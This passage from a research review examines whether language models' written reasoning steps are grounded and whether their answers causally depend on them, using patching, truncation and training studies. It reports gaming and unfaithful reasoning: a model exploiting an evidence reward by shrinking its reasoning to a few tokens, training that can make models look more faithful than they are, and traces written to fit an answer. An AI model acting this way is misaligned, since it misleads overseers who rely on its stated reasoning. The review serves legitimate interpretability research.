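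Researchers could run such a study with existing tools, by forcing the model to answer after each step to find the point where its answer stops changing, then having a judge like the one in GRACE label the steps before and after that point. They would need to control for each step's position, because early steps often restate the input and later ones draw conclusions, which are harder to get right. They could do this by comparing steps at the same position in traces where the answer settled early and traces where it settled late.

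They would also need to separate right answers from wrong ones, because wrong answers are often harder to support from the input.

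## Evidence on whether stated steps feed the answer

Activation patching can test individually whether each step contributed to the answer, which knowing when the answer formed does not show. It changes the model's activations rather than the text, so there is no altered sentence for the model to detect.

### Patching one step of a two-hop lookup

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built lookup problems from facts of the form "The r of X is Y". Every fact the model needs is in the prompt, so a correct step is always grounded. The names are made-up words, so the model can't answer from memory. The model must write the result of each lookup, or hop, on its own line before answering. There are 50 problems of each length from two to six hops.

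Part of the lighthouse passage can serve as a two-hop problem:

- The county of Kerrin is Dunmore.
- The seat of Dunmore is Ashby.
- The seat of Fenwick is Holt.

The question asks for the seat of Kerrin's county. A test of step 1 would run as follows:

1. **Clean run:** the model writes "Step 1: Dunmore", "Step 2: Ashby" and "Answer: Ashby".
2. **Counterfactual run:** the researchers change the first fact to "The county of Kerrin is Fenwick". The model now writes "Step 1: Fenwick", and they save its activations for the word "Fenwick" at one layer.
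3. **Patched run:** they return to the original prompt and the original step 1, replace the activations for "Dunmore" at that layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue.
4. **Scoring:** the step counts as load-bearing if the model answers Holt. Ashby counts as unchanged, and any other answer as disrupted.

During the patched run, the prompt and the written step both still name Dunmore. A model that ignores its steps and works from the prompt should answer Ashby. The third fact lets a model that follows the patched step find the seat of Fenwick.

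This criterion is stricter than that of Lanham and colleagues, who counted any change of answer. A patch can produce a wrong answer just by disturbing the computation, which does not show that the model used the step's content.

### How often the answer followed the step

The table gives the main result for Qwen3-4B and the controls that help interpret it. The main patches were at layer 8 of 36.

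| What the researchers patched | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stated step | Whether the answer follows the step | 76.9% gave the predicted answer |
| A random position outside the step | Whether the same activations would work anywhere | 11.3% gave the predicted answer |
| The fact in the prompt | How often a changed fact reaches the answer | 83% gave the predicted answer |
| A position after the answer | Whether the scoring produces false positives | 0% changed the answer |
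| The stated step, using a name absent from the prompt | Whether the model just repeats whatever name is inserted | 1–15% gave the inserted name |

So for most steps, the answer depended on what the step stated. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% as a ceiling and report that the steps reach about 96% of it, but 76.9 is about 93% of 83.

The rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% from two hops to six. In Jia and Mu's corruption tests, by contrast, models usually followed errors more often on harder problems. Qwen3-4B usually relied on its written steps even on two-hop problems, which might seem easy to solve without them.

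Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, with an overall rate of 54.8%. The rate fell from 68.4% on two-hop problems to 29.7% on six-hop problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the model's answers depend less on its stated reasoning as problems get longer.

Some of that fall may come from mistakes the model makes after the patched step. When researchers patch step 1 of a six-hop problem, the model reaches the predicted answer only if it gets the next five lookups right. Qwen3-1.7B produced a correct, properly formatted solution to only 120 of the 250 original problems, so it may often have used the patched step and then made a mistake. Editing the text also worked less often on longer problems, with a success rate of at least 77% at two hops and at most 49% at six.

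Copying may also raise the rates on short problems. The last step names the answer, so a model can follow a patch there by repeating the name. Last steps are half of all steps in two-hop problems and a sixth in six-hop problems. If patches worked only on last steps, the rate would fall from 50% to 17%, so copying cannot explain Qwen3-4B's steady results, but it could explain much of Qwen3-1.7B's. If patches to the last step always worked, the other five steps in a six-hop problem would need a rate of only about 16% to produce the observed 30%. The published rates are grouped by problem length, not step position, so we can't tell from them how much copying contributes.

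### What the results say about grounded steps

An input check would pass the correct steps of both models, but the answer followed the patched step much more often in one model than in the other. This measured difference is of a kind that, by the invariance argument, a check cannot detect.

The results also show that a model's answer can depend on most of its grounded steps. An auditor who knew that Qwen3-4B had written a correct trace for one of these lookups could reasonably assume that most of the steps affected the answer. But that assumption would rest on tests of this model on this task, not on the trace having passed the check.

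The study also cannot show whether a model is more likely to use a trace that passes a check. That would require comparing the rate of use among traces that pass with the rate among traces that fail. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane removed most of the failing traces by keeping only runs with a correct answer in the required format (224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B).

Both models are small and from the same family, and the task is artificial. The models have to write each intermediate result in a fixed format, as a single name that the next lookup needs. A step in ordinary reasoning may contain several claims, or restate something the model can easily get elsewhere.

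### Why text editing gave a higher figure

The researchers also edited the text of the same steps, deleted what followed and let Qwen3-4B continue. It gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. In matched cases, 111 steps passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test, a net difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference was 20.2 points at two hops and 6.6 at six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates causal faithfulness and advise treating its scores as upper bounds. They suggest that a model may change its answer because it rereads a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent.

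The gap could also mean that patching understates dependence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the activations for "Dunmore" at earlier layers unchanged, and later words can still draw on them, so the model may receive both "Dunmore" and "Fenwick" from the same step. Editing the text removes "Dunmore" from that step at every layer. When two names differ in token count, the patch also covers only part of the longer one.

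Patching at an earlier layer reduces the first problem but creates another. The earliest activations mostly represent the word itself, so replacing them is close to editing the text, the method that patching was meant to improve on. Patching at layer 4 gave 78.3%, slightly more than at layer 8. By layer 20 the effect had disappeared, probably because information from the step had already reached the later words.

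### A pilot study that found little dependence

A smaller study reached a very different result for one of the same models. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compared runs with a written trace and runs without one. They replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from the run without a trace, then measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of random tokens outside the trace. Leaving aside some minimum values that prevent division by very small numbers, the score at each layer is:

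score = max(0, trace drop − control drop) ÷ (trace drop + control drop)

If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching random tokens lowers it by 0.2, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Bypass, the paper's term for not relying on the trace, is 1 minus the score.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over layers and prompts. Each model answered 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts to answer.

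| Model | Average score | Share of layers with a score above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0% |

Qwen3-4B relied on most of its steps in the lookup study but scored zero at every layer here, while Qwen3-1.7B scored higher. The different tasks may explain part of this reversal, because a model can often guess a yes-or-no answer from general knowledge but not a made-up name.

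The score's formula is another likely reason. A score of zero can mean that patching the trace did almost nothing. But the score would also be zero if patching the trace and patching random tokens each caused a drop of 2.0, even though the answer depended heavily on the trace. The score therefore measures whether the trace matters *more* than other text, while the lookup study measured whether the answer followed a particular step.

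Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also point out that the model may read the trace in early layers and move the information to other positions, so a low score at a later layer does not establish bypass. In their appendix, they less carefully conclude that the answer is functionally independent of the trace. They tested ten questions about common misconceptions, scoring one true and one false answer for each, this time replacing the activations with noise. Seventeen of the 20 scores were zero and the highest was 0.009.

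On grade-school math, the reported scores are higher for problems that need more calculation, which fits the results from corrupting text. But the study is too small to rank models reliably, and the rows for Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, possibly because of a copying error.

Its synthetic prompts also contain reasoning that the researchers wrote. One includes the argument that Paris must be in South America because it sounds like Paraguay. A model might reasonably ignore such an argument and still rely on its own reasoning.

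### Accurate activations, inaccurate explanations

Other researchers have tried to create the connection during training. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models to write a rationale followed by a claim that a program can check. For a mathematical proof, the claim is whether the proof checker Lean accepts it. For a position in the board game Go, the claim is the chance of winning according to the Go engine KataGo.

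During training, a simple classifier reads the average of the activations over the rationale and predicts the program's verdict. The total loss combines three errors:

L = L(text) + λ₁ × L(claim) + λ₂ × L(classifier)

The last term rewards the model for making the verdict readable from the rationale's activations. Unlike an input check, it does not compare the rationale's words with the input.

Ananthula and Kumarappan then ran harder tests. They checked whether the classifier could read the verdict and whether its prediction changed when they swapped in a rationale for a different verdict. They also checked whether patching the rationale's activations changed the claim the model wrote, and whether the written output was correct. The table compares models trained with and without the classifier loss.

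| Task | Verdict readable | Follows a swapped rationale | Patching changes the claim | What the trained model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic states | 100% vs 9% | 100% vs 8% | 73–89% vs 31% | Correct claims |
| Lean proofs | 100% vs 51% | 100% vs 51% | No clear advantage | 64% of claims correct |
| Go positions | 81% vs 25% | 55% vs 20% | Not reported | Not assessed |
| Computer code | 99% vs 29% | 0.98 vs −0.03 (influence score) | Not reported | Correct claims, wrong explanations |

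The clearest causal result comes from the synthetic task, which used a two-layer model and 64 pairs of examples per test. Patching the rationale's activations after the first layer usually changed the claim to match the inserted activations. Patching them after the second layer never did, because no later layer could carry the change from the rationale to the claim.

Results on the proof task are more mixed. In some tests, Ananthula and Kumarappan paired a broken proof with a rationale that called it sound, or a sound proof with a critical rationale. The predictions of the classifier that read the rationale matched the rationale every time and the proof only 1% of the time. The classifier passed the swap test by following rationales that the proofs contradicted, so an explanation can influence a prediction without being grounded.

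The same model wrote the correct claim only 64% of the time, even though the classifier could always recover the verdict from the model's activations. Patching the rationale strongly affected the classifier but had no clear advantage in changing the model's claim. Patching changed the claim more in a control model whose classifier had been trained on the wrong part of the text.

The low figures for models trained without the classifier loss are also hard to interpret. In the Go experiment, those models' classifiers were never trained, so they would have failed even if the activations contained the verdict. A better comparison would be to train a new probe on each finished model. In the synthetic task, patching still changed 31% of the claims in the model whose verdict the classifier could not read, so that model's rationale carried some information it used.

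The code task shows the largest gap between activations and text. The model correctly labeled the running time of a selection sort, which sorts a list using nested loops, as O(n²). But in its explanation, it described code that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the running time as O(n). The running time in the explanation was correct in about 18% of the reviewed examples, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

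The experiment shows that the classifier loss could not correct the text. Raising its weight from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, because the classifier's error had already fallen almost to zero during the first pass through the data. The training data paired code with explanations of other code, which partly caused this failure, so the experiment does not show that models trained on accurate explanations would write inaccurate ones.

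Ananthula and Kumarappan call these explanations unfaithful because they describe a different algorithm from the one in the model's claim. They say this does not test causal faithfulness. In this report's terms, the explanations are ungrounded. A judge that compared them with the code would probably reject them, although the classifier's score was nearly perfect.

### Agreement is a poor guide to causal effect

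*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* tested whether a measure of how closely a model's reasoning matches its internal processing predicts causal effects, which could let researchers skip these interventions. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable concept.

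The researchers compared two runs of the same question, one in which the model answered directly and one in which it reasoned first. They recorded the features active at the position of the answer in each run, then calculated three scores for how well the two sets matched. To measure causal effect, they removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded the fall in the answer's probability:

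Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | shared features removed)

The agreement scores were generally fairly high, but they were at most weakly correlated with Δp. Across five models and four datasets, the average rank correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.22, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the examples in the same order. When one agreement score was above its median, Δp was above its median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

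For Qwen3-8B on easy science questions, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.94 on average. In control tests, removing random features that the runs did not share lowered it by 0.14 to 0.18, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. But removing the same number of the most strongly active features also lowered it by 0.94. Features may matter here mainly because they are strongly active, and strongly active features may be the most likely to appear in both runs.

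Another study suggests that the features that stand out most do not always have the largest effect. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein added features from a run with reasoning to a run without it. This raised the probability of the correct answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but not reliably in one with 70 million. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often helped more than those that differed most between the runs. However, the study used separate autoencoders for the two kinds of run, so their features are not directly comparable.

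A large Δp does not show that the written steps produced the answer. A model could pick Ashby directly from the passage and then write a trace to match. The features that represent Ashby could then be active in both runs, and removing them would lower the answer's probability in either one. The model would score well on agreement and on Δp without using any of its steps.

The differences between tasks point to the same problem. Δp measures support for an answer the model can already give without reasoning, so it may be highest where the written steps are least necessary. Qwen3-8B's average Δp was 0.92 on easy science questions and 0.17 on grade-school math. In tests that shortened or corrupted the trace, answers to easy science questions depended very little on it, while small models often needed written steps for the math. Some of the difference in Δp may arise because a model that is unsure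 of its direct answer has less probability to lose.

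## Training and system designs that make answers depend on grounded steps

Most of the experiments so far tested whether existing models use their written steps. Researchers have also tried to build or train models that do. They can restrict the information available when the system answers, reward steps that the input supports, or reward answers that depend on the steps. Papers describe both kinds of reward as making reasoning more faithful, but the first compares the steps with the input, while the second measures what happens to the answer when the steps change.

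### Building the answer from selected sentences

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, split the work among separately trained language models, a design called Selection-Inference. On the lighthouse question, it would work roughly like this:

1. A selection model reads the passage and the question, then outputs only sentence labels, such as "sentence 1" and "sentence 2". Software replaces the labels with the sentences themselves.
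2. An inference model reads those two sentences, but not the question or the rest of the passage. It writes what follows from them, which is that the lighthouse stands in Dunmore county.
3. The system adds this conclusion to the passage. The selection model now picks the conclusion and sentence 4, and the inference model concludes that the seat of the lighthouse's county is Ashby.
4. After each round, a third model decides whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, this model picks the answer option that best matches the conclusion, without seeing the passage or the question.

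A fourth model scores partial traces, so the system can explore several and keep the best.

Selecting by label makes it hard for the system to invent evidence. Creswell and Shanahan tested this on school science questions that came with relevant facts and distractors. Selection-Inference made up facts less than 1% of the time, while a model that wrote a proof and then an answer did so on 60% of problems. The comparison model also had other problems, answering only 7.8% of the questions correctly. Without distractors, the rates of made-up facts were 1% and 10%.

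Two other systems in the same test help to show which part of the design does what.

| System | What it answers from | Problems with made-up facts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | Last conclusion and the options | 0% | 72.9% |
| Free-form proof, then the same answering step | Last conclusion and the options | 40% | 76.2% |
| EntailmentWriter, an earlier system that also uses labels | Whole input and its proof | 0% | 35.0% |
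| Free-form proof and answer | Whole input and its proof | 60% | 7.8% |

The labels supply the grounding, and the restricted answering step supplies the dependence on the trace. A system can have either without the other.

Creswell and Shanahan also removed the facts from a set of logic puzzles, leaving only the rules. EntailmentWriter's accuracy barely changed (53.5% to 53.4%), while Selection-Inference's fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mostly because it responded that it could not answer. Creswell and Shanahan took this as evidence that Selection-Inference uses its trace, but a model that reasoned directly from the facts would also have failed without them. The design is better evidence, because on the science questions the answering model receives only the last conclusion and the options.

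That guarantee covers only what passes between the modules, not what happens inside them. The selection model reads the whole passage, so it could choose Ashby because Ashby comes last, then select sentences that support that choice. The final answer would come from grounded steps, but the model would have chosen those steps to fit the answer. The inference model could also draw on remembered facts instead of the sentences it receives. Withholding the question makes it harder for that model to work toward a particular answer, but Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge they cannot guarantee that each conclusion follows.

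The design also requires training examples with complete proofs and a passage that already contains the relevant facts. A modern reasoning model, by contrast, usually has access to the whole input until it answers. Researchers who want such a model to use its steps must train it to do so.

### Rewarding supported steps

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a single model for well-supported reasoning on questions that require facts from several documents. For some questions, a necessary document is missing, and the correct response is "I don't know".

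The goal is to maximize the probability that the evidence in the trace is exactly the evidence the question requires:

maximize P(φ(τ) = E(q))

Here E(q) is the smallest set of facts that answers question q, and φ(τ) is what Gui and colleagues call the set of facts that trace τ uses. In practice, a verifier judges from the text which facts those are, so the objective is about grounding in this report's terms.

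The training reward has two parts. The first scores the answer, with values based on how often the model was right or wrong before training. Suppose the model was right 60% of the time, wrong 16% of the time, and otherwise refused needlessly. It then receives 0.16 for a correct response, 0 for a needless refusal and −0.60 for a wrong answer. When the documents contain the answer, attempting it has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model is more than 79% likely to be right (0.60 ÷ 0.76).

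The second part applies to individual steps. If a trace gets a higher reward than the model's other attempts at the same question, training reinforces only its supported steps, and if it gets a lower reward, training discourages only its unsupported steps.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Rewarding correct answers alone brought no meaningful improvement. The next table separates the two parts of the reward, averaging over three sets of questions.

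| Training | Correct responses | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Reward for correct answers | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| New answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Step rewards only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The new answer reward, which does not check steps, produced most of the drop in wrong answers. Adding the step rewards lowered wrong answers by another 1.5 points and raised correct responses by 2.6 points.

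None of the main experiments tests whether the model's answer causally depends on its trace. The closest one deletes a necessary document, but a model could detect the missing information directly from the input and refuse to answer without using its trace. The invariance argument applies to the verifier's reward as it does to any input check.

### Measuring dependence and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scores that researchers can use both to evaluate a reasoning trace and to reward it.

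Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a truncation measure. It cuts the trace after each token and records the probability of the model's original answer. With p(k) for the probability after k tokens and p(T) for the probability after the full trace:

CIR = (1 ÷ T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. The invented example below cuts the lighthouse trace after each step instead of each token.

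| Trace shown to the model | Probability of "Ashby" | Divergence from the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| All three steps | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is 0.23. A model that already gave Ashby a probability of 0.9 after step 1, and kept it there, would score 0.

A high CIR does not show that the reasoning produced the answer, because the model may be copying an answer stated at the end of the trace, as in Garcia's experiments.

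Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) partly addresses this by deleting the answer from the trace. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to answer from the remaining text, once with the original question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 otherwise

SR suits calculations better than lookups. For the TV problem, deleting "7.2%" leaves "0.24 × 0.3 =", so the second model should reach 7.2% both times, giving an SR of 1. The lighthouse trace would probably score 0 because nothing in it names the town once "Ashby" is deleted, although the second model can still find the name in the passage.

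Neither score checks the trace against the input. A model that misreads the question could still score well on both by reasoning clearly from its mistake and using every step.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the puzzles and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. Rewarding correct answers therefore did not consistently increase or decrease the model's use of its trace.

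They checked what these low scores meant by training other copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning were about 5 points less accurate on average than those that did not, but they were 18 points more accurate on the remaining tasks. The lack of benefit where the scores were low supports the scores with evidence that neither formula uses.

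### Raising both scores

In the next experiment, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the smaller model on the reasoning from these solutions, without the final answers, and then rewarded it for correct answers as before. These are the approximate scores after both stages.

| Expert solutions | CIR | SR |
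|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without the examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This is fairly strong evidence that better written steps can lead a model to depend on them. The training did not reward CIR, so it did not directly optimize the model for the truncation test.

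This result differs from that of the image persuasion study, where imitating a larger model's rationales improved grounding but didn't generally make answers more sensitive to the evidence. The results differ possibly because the puzzles require long manipulations, such as flipping and cropping a grid of numbers. Writing the intermediate grids may make the answer much easier to find, whereas a model can judge an image without writing anything. The studies also used different measures. CIR measures how much the answer depends on the trace, while evidence sensitivity measures how much it depends on the input.

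Yu and colleagues then tried doing without expert solutions. They added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = correctness + CIR, or reward = correctness + SR

Rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and accuracy was about the same as with rewards for correct answers alone. The effect of the SR reward on CIR is more informative, because SR depends only on text, so rewarding it cannot directly favor a model that uses its trace. The rise in CIR suggests that using the clearer steps was also easier or more accurate, much as small transformers learned to use a written step when it was simpler to evaluate than the prompt.

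A reward for SR could also lead a model to copy the question into its trace, which would let the second model answer without seeing the original. Yu and colleagues tested for this by removing paraphrases of the question before calculating SR. The improvement remained, so copying does not explain all of it. They had no comparable test for whether a model raises CIR by delaying its answer and then copying it, but SR also rose, which makes that less likely.

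### Training on altered steps

A model trained on an intervention may learn to pass that particular test. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained models on one kind of intervention and evaluated them with another.

LIFT replaces a reasoning step with an unrelated fact, rewritten in the style of the original. "Kerrin Island belongs to Dunmore county" might become a statement about the capital of Japan. The model continues from there, and the score is the fall in the log-probability of its original answer:

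score = log P(answer | original trace) − log P(answer | altered trace)

A score of 1 means the original answer became about 2.7 times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues kept traces that scored from 0.5 to 8, because scores above 8 usually came from gibberish. They trained the model on what it wrote after the altered step, but not on the altered step itself. They also appended the correct answer to the higher-scoring traces to protect accuracy.

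This training could teach a model to go wrong whenever the text contains an odd sentence. Truncation tests for this because it adds no odd sentence and never appears in the training data. The next table compares LIFT's average results on grade-school math with those of copies of the same models trained only on final answers.

| Model | Score after replacing a step | Score after truncation | Accuracy |
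|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90% → 90% |

Both scores rose for all three models, and they also rose on two other sets of questions, so the models had learned more than a reaction to unrelated facts. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but the error ranges they give for Mistral's accuracy on these problems do not overlap.

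The size of LIFT's improvement is hard to judge because the comparison models were trained only on final answers. That training may have taught them to answer without using a trace, which would lower their truncation scores and make LIFT's gain look larger than it is. Measuring the models before either kind of training would show how much of the difference comes from LIFT.

Another experiment suggests that LIFT can make reasoning more fragile. When the training data did not include the correct answers, Qwen3-8B's replacement score on the math problems rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%. Models that catch and correct an altered step score low on such tests, so rewarding high scores can discourage a model from checking its reasoning against the input. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is.

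### Rewarding dependence on part of an image

*Evidence-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to the input instead of the trace. During training, it removes visual information from a region that probably contains the evidence and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

s(region) = log P(answer | image) − log P(answer | image without the region)

It does the same for three other regions of similar size. The evidence margin, m, compares the first result with the others on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive margin means the answer depends more on the proposed evidence than on unrelated parts of the image. Training multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a number that rises from near 0 to near 1 as m increases.

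In one example, a model correctly counts four wheels on a car in two separate attempts. In one, it assumes that a sedan has two wheels in front and two behind, and the attempt scores 0.11. In the other, which scores 0.78, it finds one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare.

The regions come from existing object labels, not from annotations for each question, so some will miss the evidence. Before training, removing the chosen region had a larger effect than removing the others on 63% of counting questions, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing a random object's region instead reduced the average margin from 0.268 to 0.015, so the signal depends on what the region contains.

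The paper evaluates training mainly by accuracy on nine benchmarks, a measure that doesn't depend on the evidence margin. Training with the evidence reward raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8%, while rewarding only correct answers on the same data gave 61.2%. The gap between these two trained models probably overstates the benefit of the evidence reward, because the answer-only model's accuracy on one benchmark, MMMU, fell from 66% to 36% during training. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the evidence reward improved on the original model by only 1.3 points.

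Higher accuracy alone does not show that a model's answers depend on evidence, but one change in behavior is consistent with that effect. When asked for the mass of a cement truck and given only a blank image, the original model picked the plausible option, which was marked correct. The trained model replied that it could not tell from the image.

A model can exploit this kind of reward, as it did in an alternative version that averaged the evidence margin over the words of the reasoning instead of measuring it for the final answer. The model learned to write only the words most closely tied to the image, and its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. It received higher rewards during training, but its accuracy rose slightly less (10.6 points, compared with 11.3). *Evidence-RL* therefore scores only the answer by default.

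Like other measures of evidence sensitivity, this reward does not require the model to use its written steps.

### Comparing the rewards on the same model

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) come close to comparing training for support with training for dependence in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*. They trained Llama-2-13B with several methods, including a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. The paper does not describe this model as checking steps against the input, so it only approximates a support reward.

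Their own method changes an operation in the trace, such as a plus to a minus, and rewards the model when its answer distribution changes:

loss = answer error − λ × KL(answers given the original trace, answers given the altered trace)

KL also measures the difference between two distributions, and λ sets its weight. The evaluation uses the same kind of edit and measures how often a correct answer changes.

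| Training | Accuracy on grade-school math | Answers changed | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.3% | 22.4% | 78.1% | 25.1% |
| Process reward model | 81.7% | 52.3% | 78.4% | 49.8% |
| Reward for dependence | 80.5% | 85.1% | 77.2% | 84.6% |

The dependence reward did best on a test much like its training. On types of edit left out of training, answers changed 64% to 76% of the time, so much of the behavior carried over, but the main results do not include the other models' scores on those edits.

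The middle row is more relevant to input checks. The process reward model did not train on these edits, yet answers changed about twice as often as after standard training. Rewarding better steps may have made the model depend on them more. The measure counts any change of answer, though, so the model may also have become easier to disrupt.

Results on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, help distinguish between these explanations. After standard training, edits that broke the logic changed 29% of correct answers, and rewordings that kept the meaning changed 34%. With the process reward model, the figures were 41% and 31%. With the dependence reward, they were 67% and 14%. Both methods made the model respond more to meaning than to wording, but the dependence reward had a much larger effect.

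The paper's summary reports gains of more than 60 points across seven domains, but the gain was 39 points on PubMedQA and 17 on Natural Questions.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward more directly in a model that plans a car's path. The model describes the scene, justifies a maneuver, names it and then outputs the path.

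The support reward comes from a critic called Pinocchio, which checks whether the image supports the description and whether each later part is consistent with what came before. One of the dependence rewards replaces the model's reasoning with reasoning for a different maneuver, then measures how much less likely the original path becomes. All the models in the table started from the same trained version and were tested in a country absent from the training data. Path error is the average distance between the model's path and the path a human driver took.

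| Reward | Path error | Reasoning and path fully consistent, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Dependence on the reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Support and consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The support reward produced the most consistent reasoning but slightly reduced path accuracy. The dependence reward produced almost the same consistency as rewarding accurate paths. But Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the critic, so this evaluation favors the support reward. Foutter and colleagues do not report how often editing either model's reasoning would change its path to match, and they acknowledge that a model could write fully consistent reasoning without using it to produce the path.

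They also added hazards, such as a fallen cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. The model trained for support recognized the hazard and changed its path accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.5% for the model trained only for accurate paths, a difference of about two scenes. The test changed the image rather than the reasoning, and it did not include the model trained for dependence.
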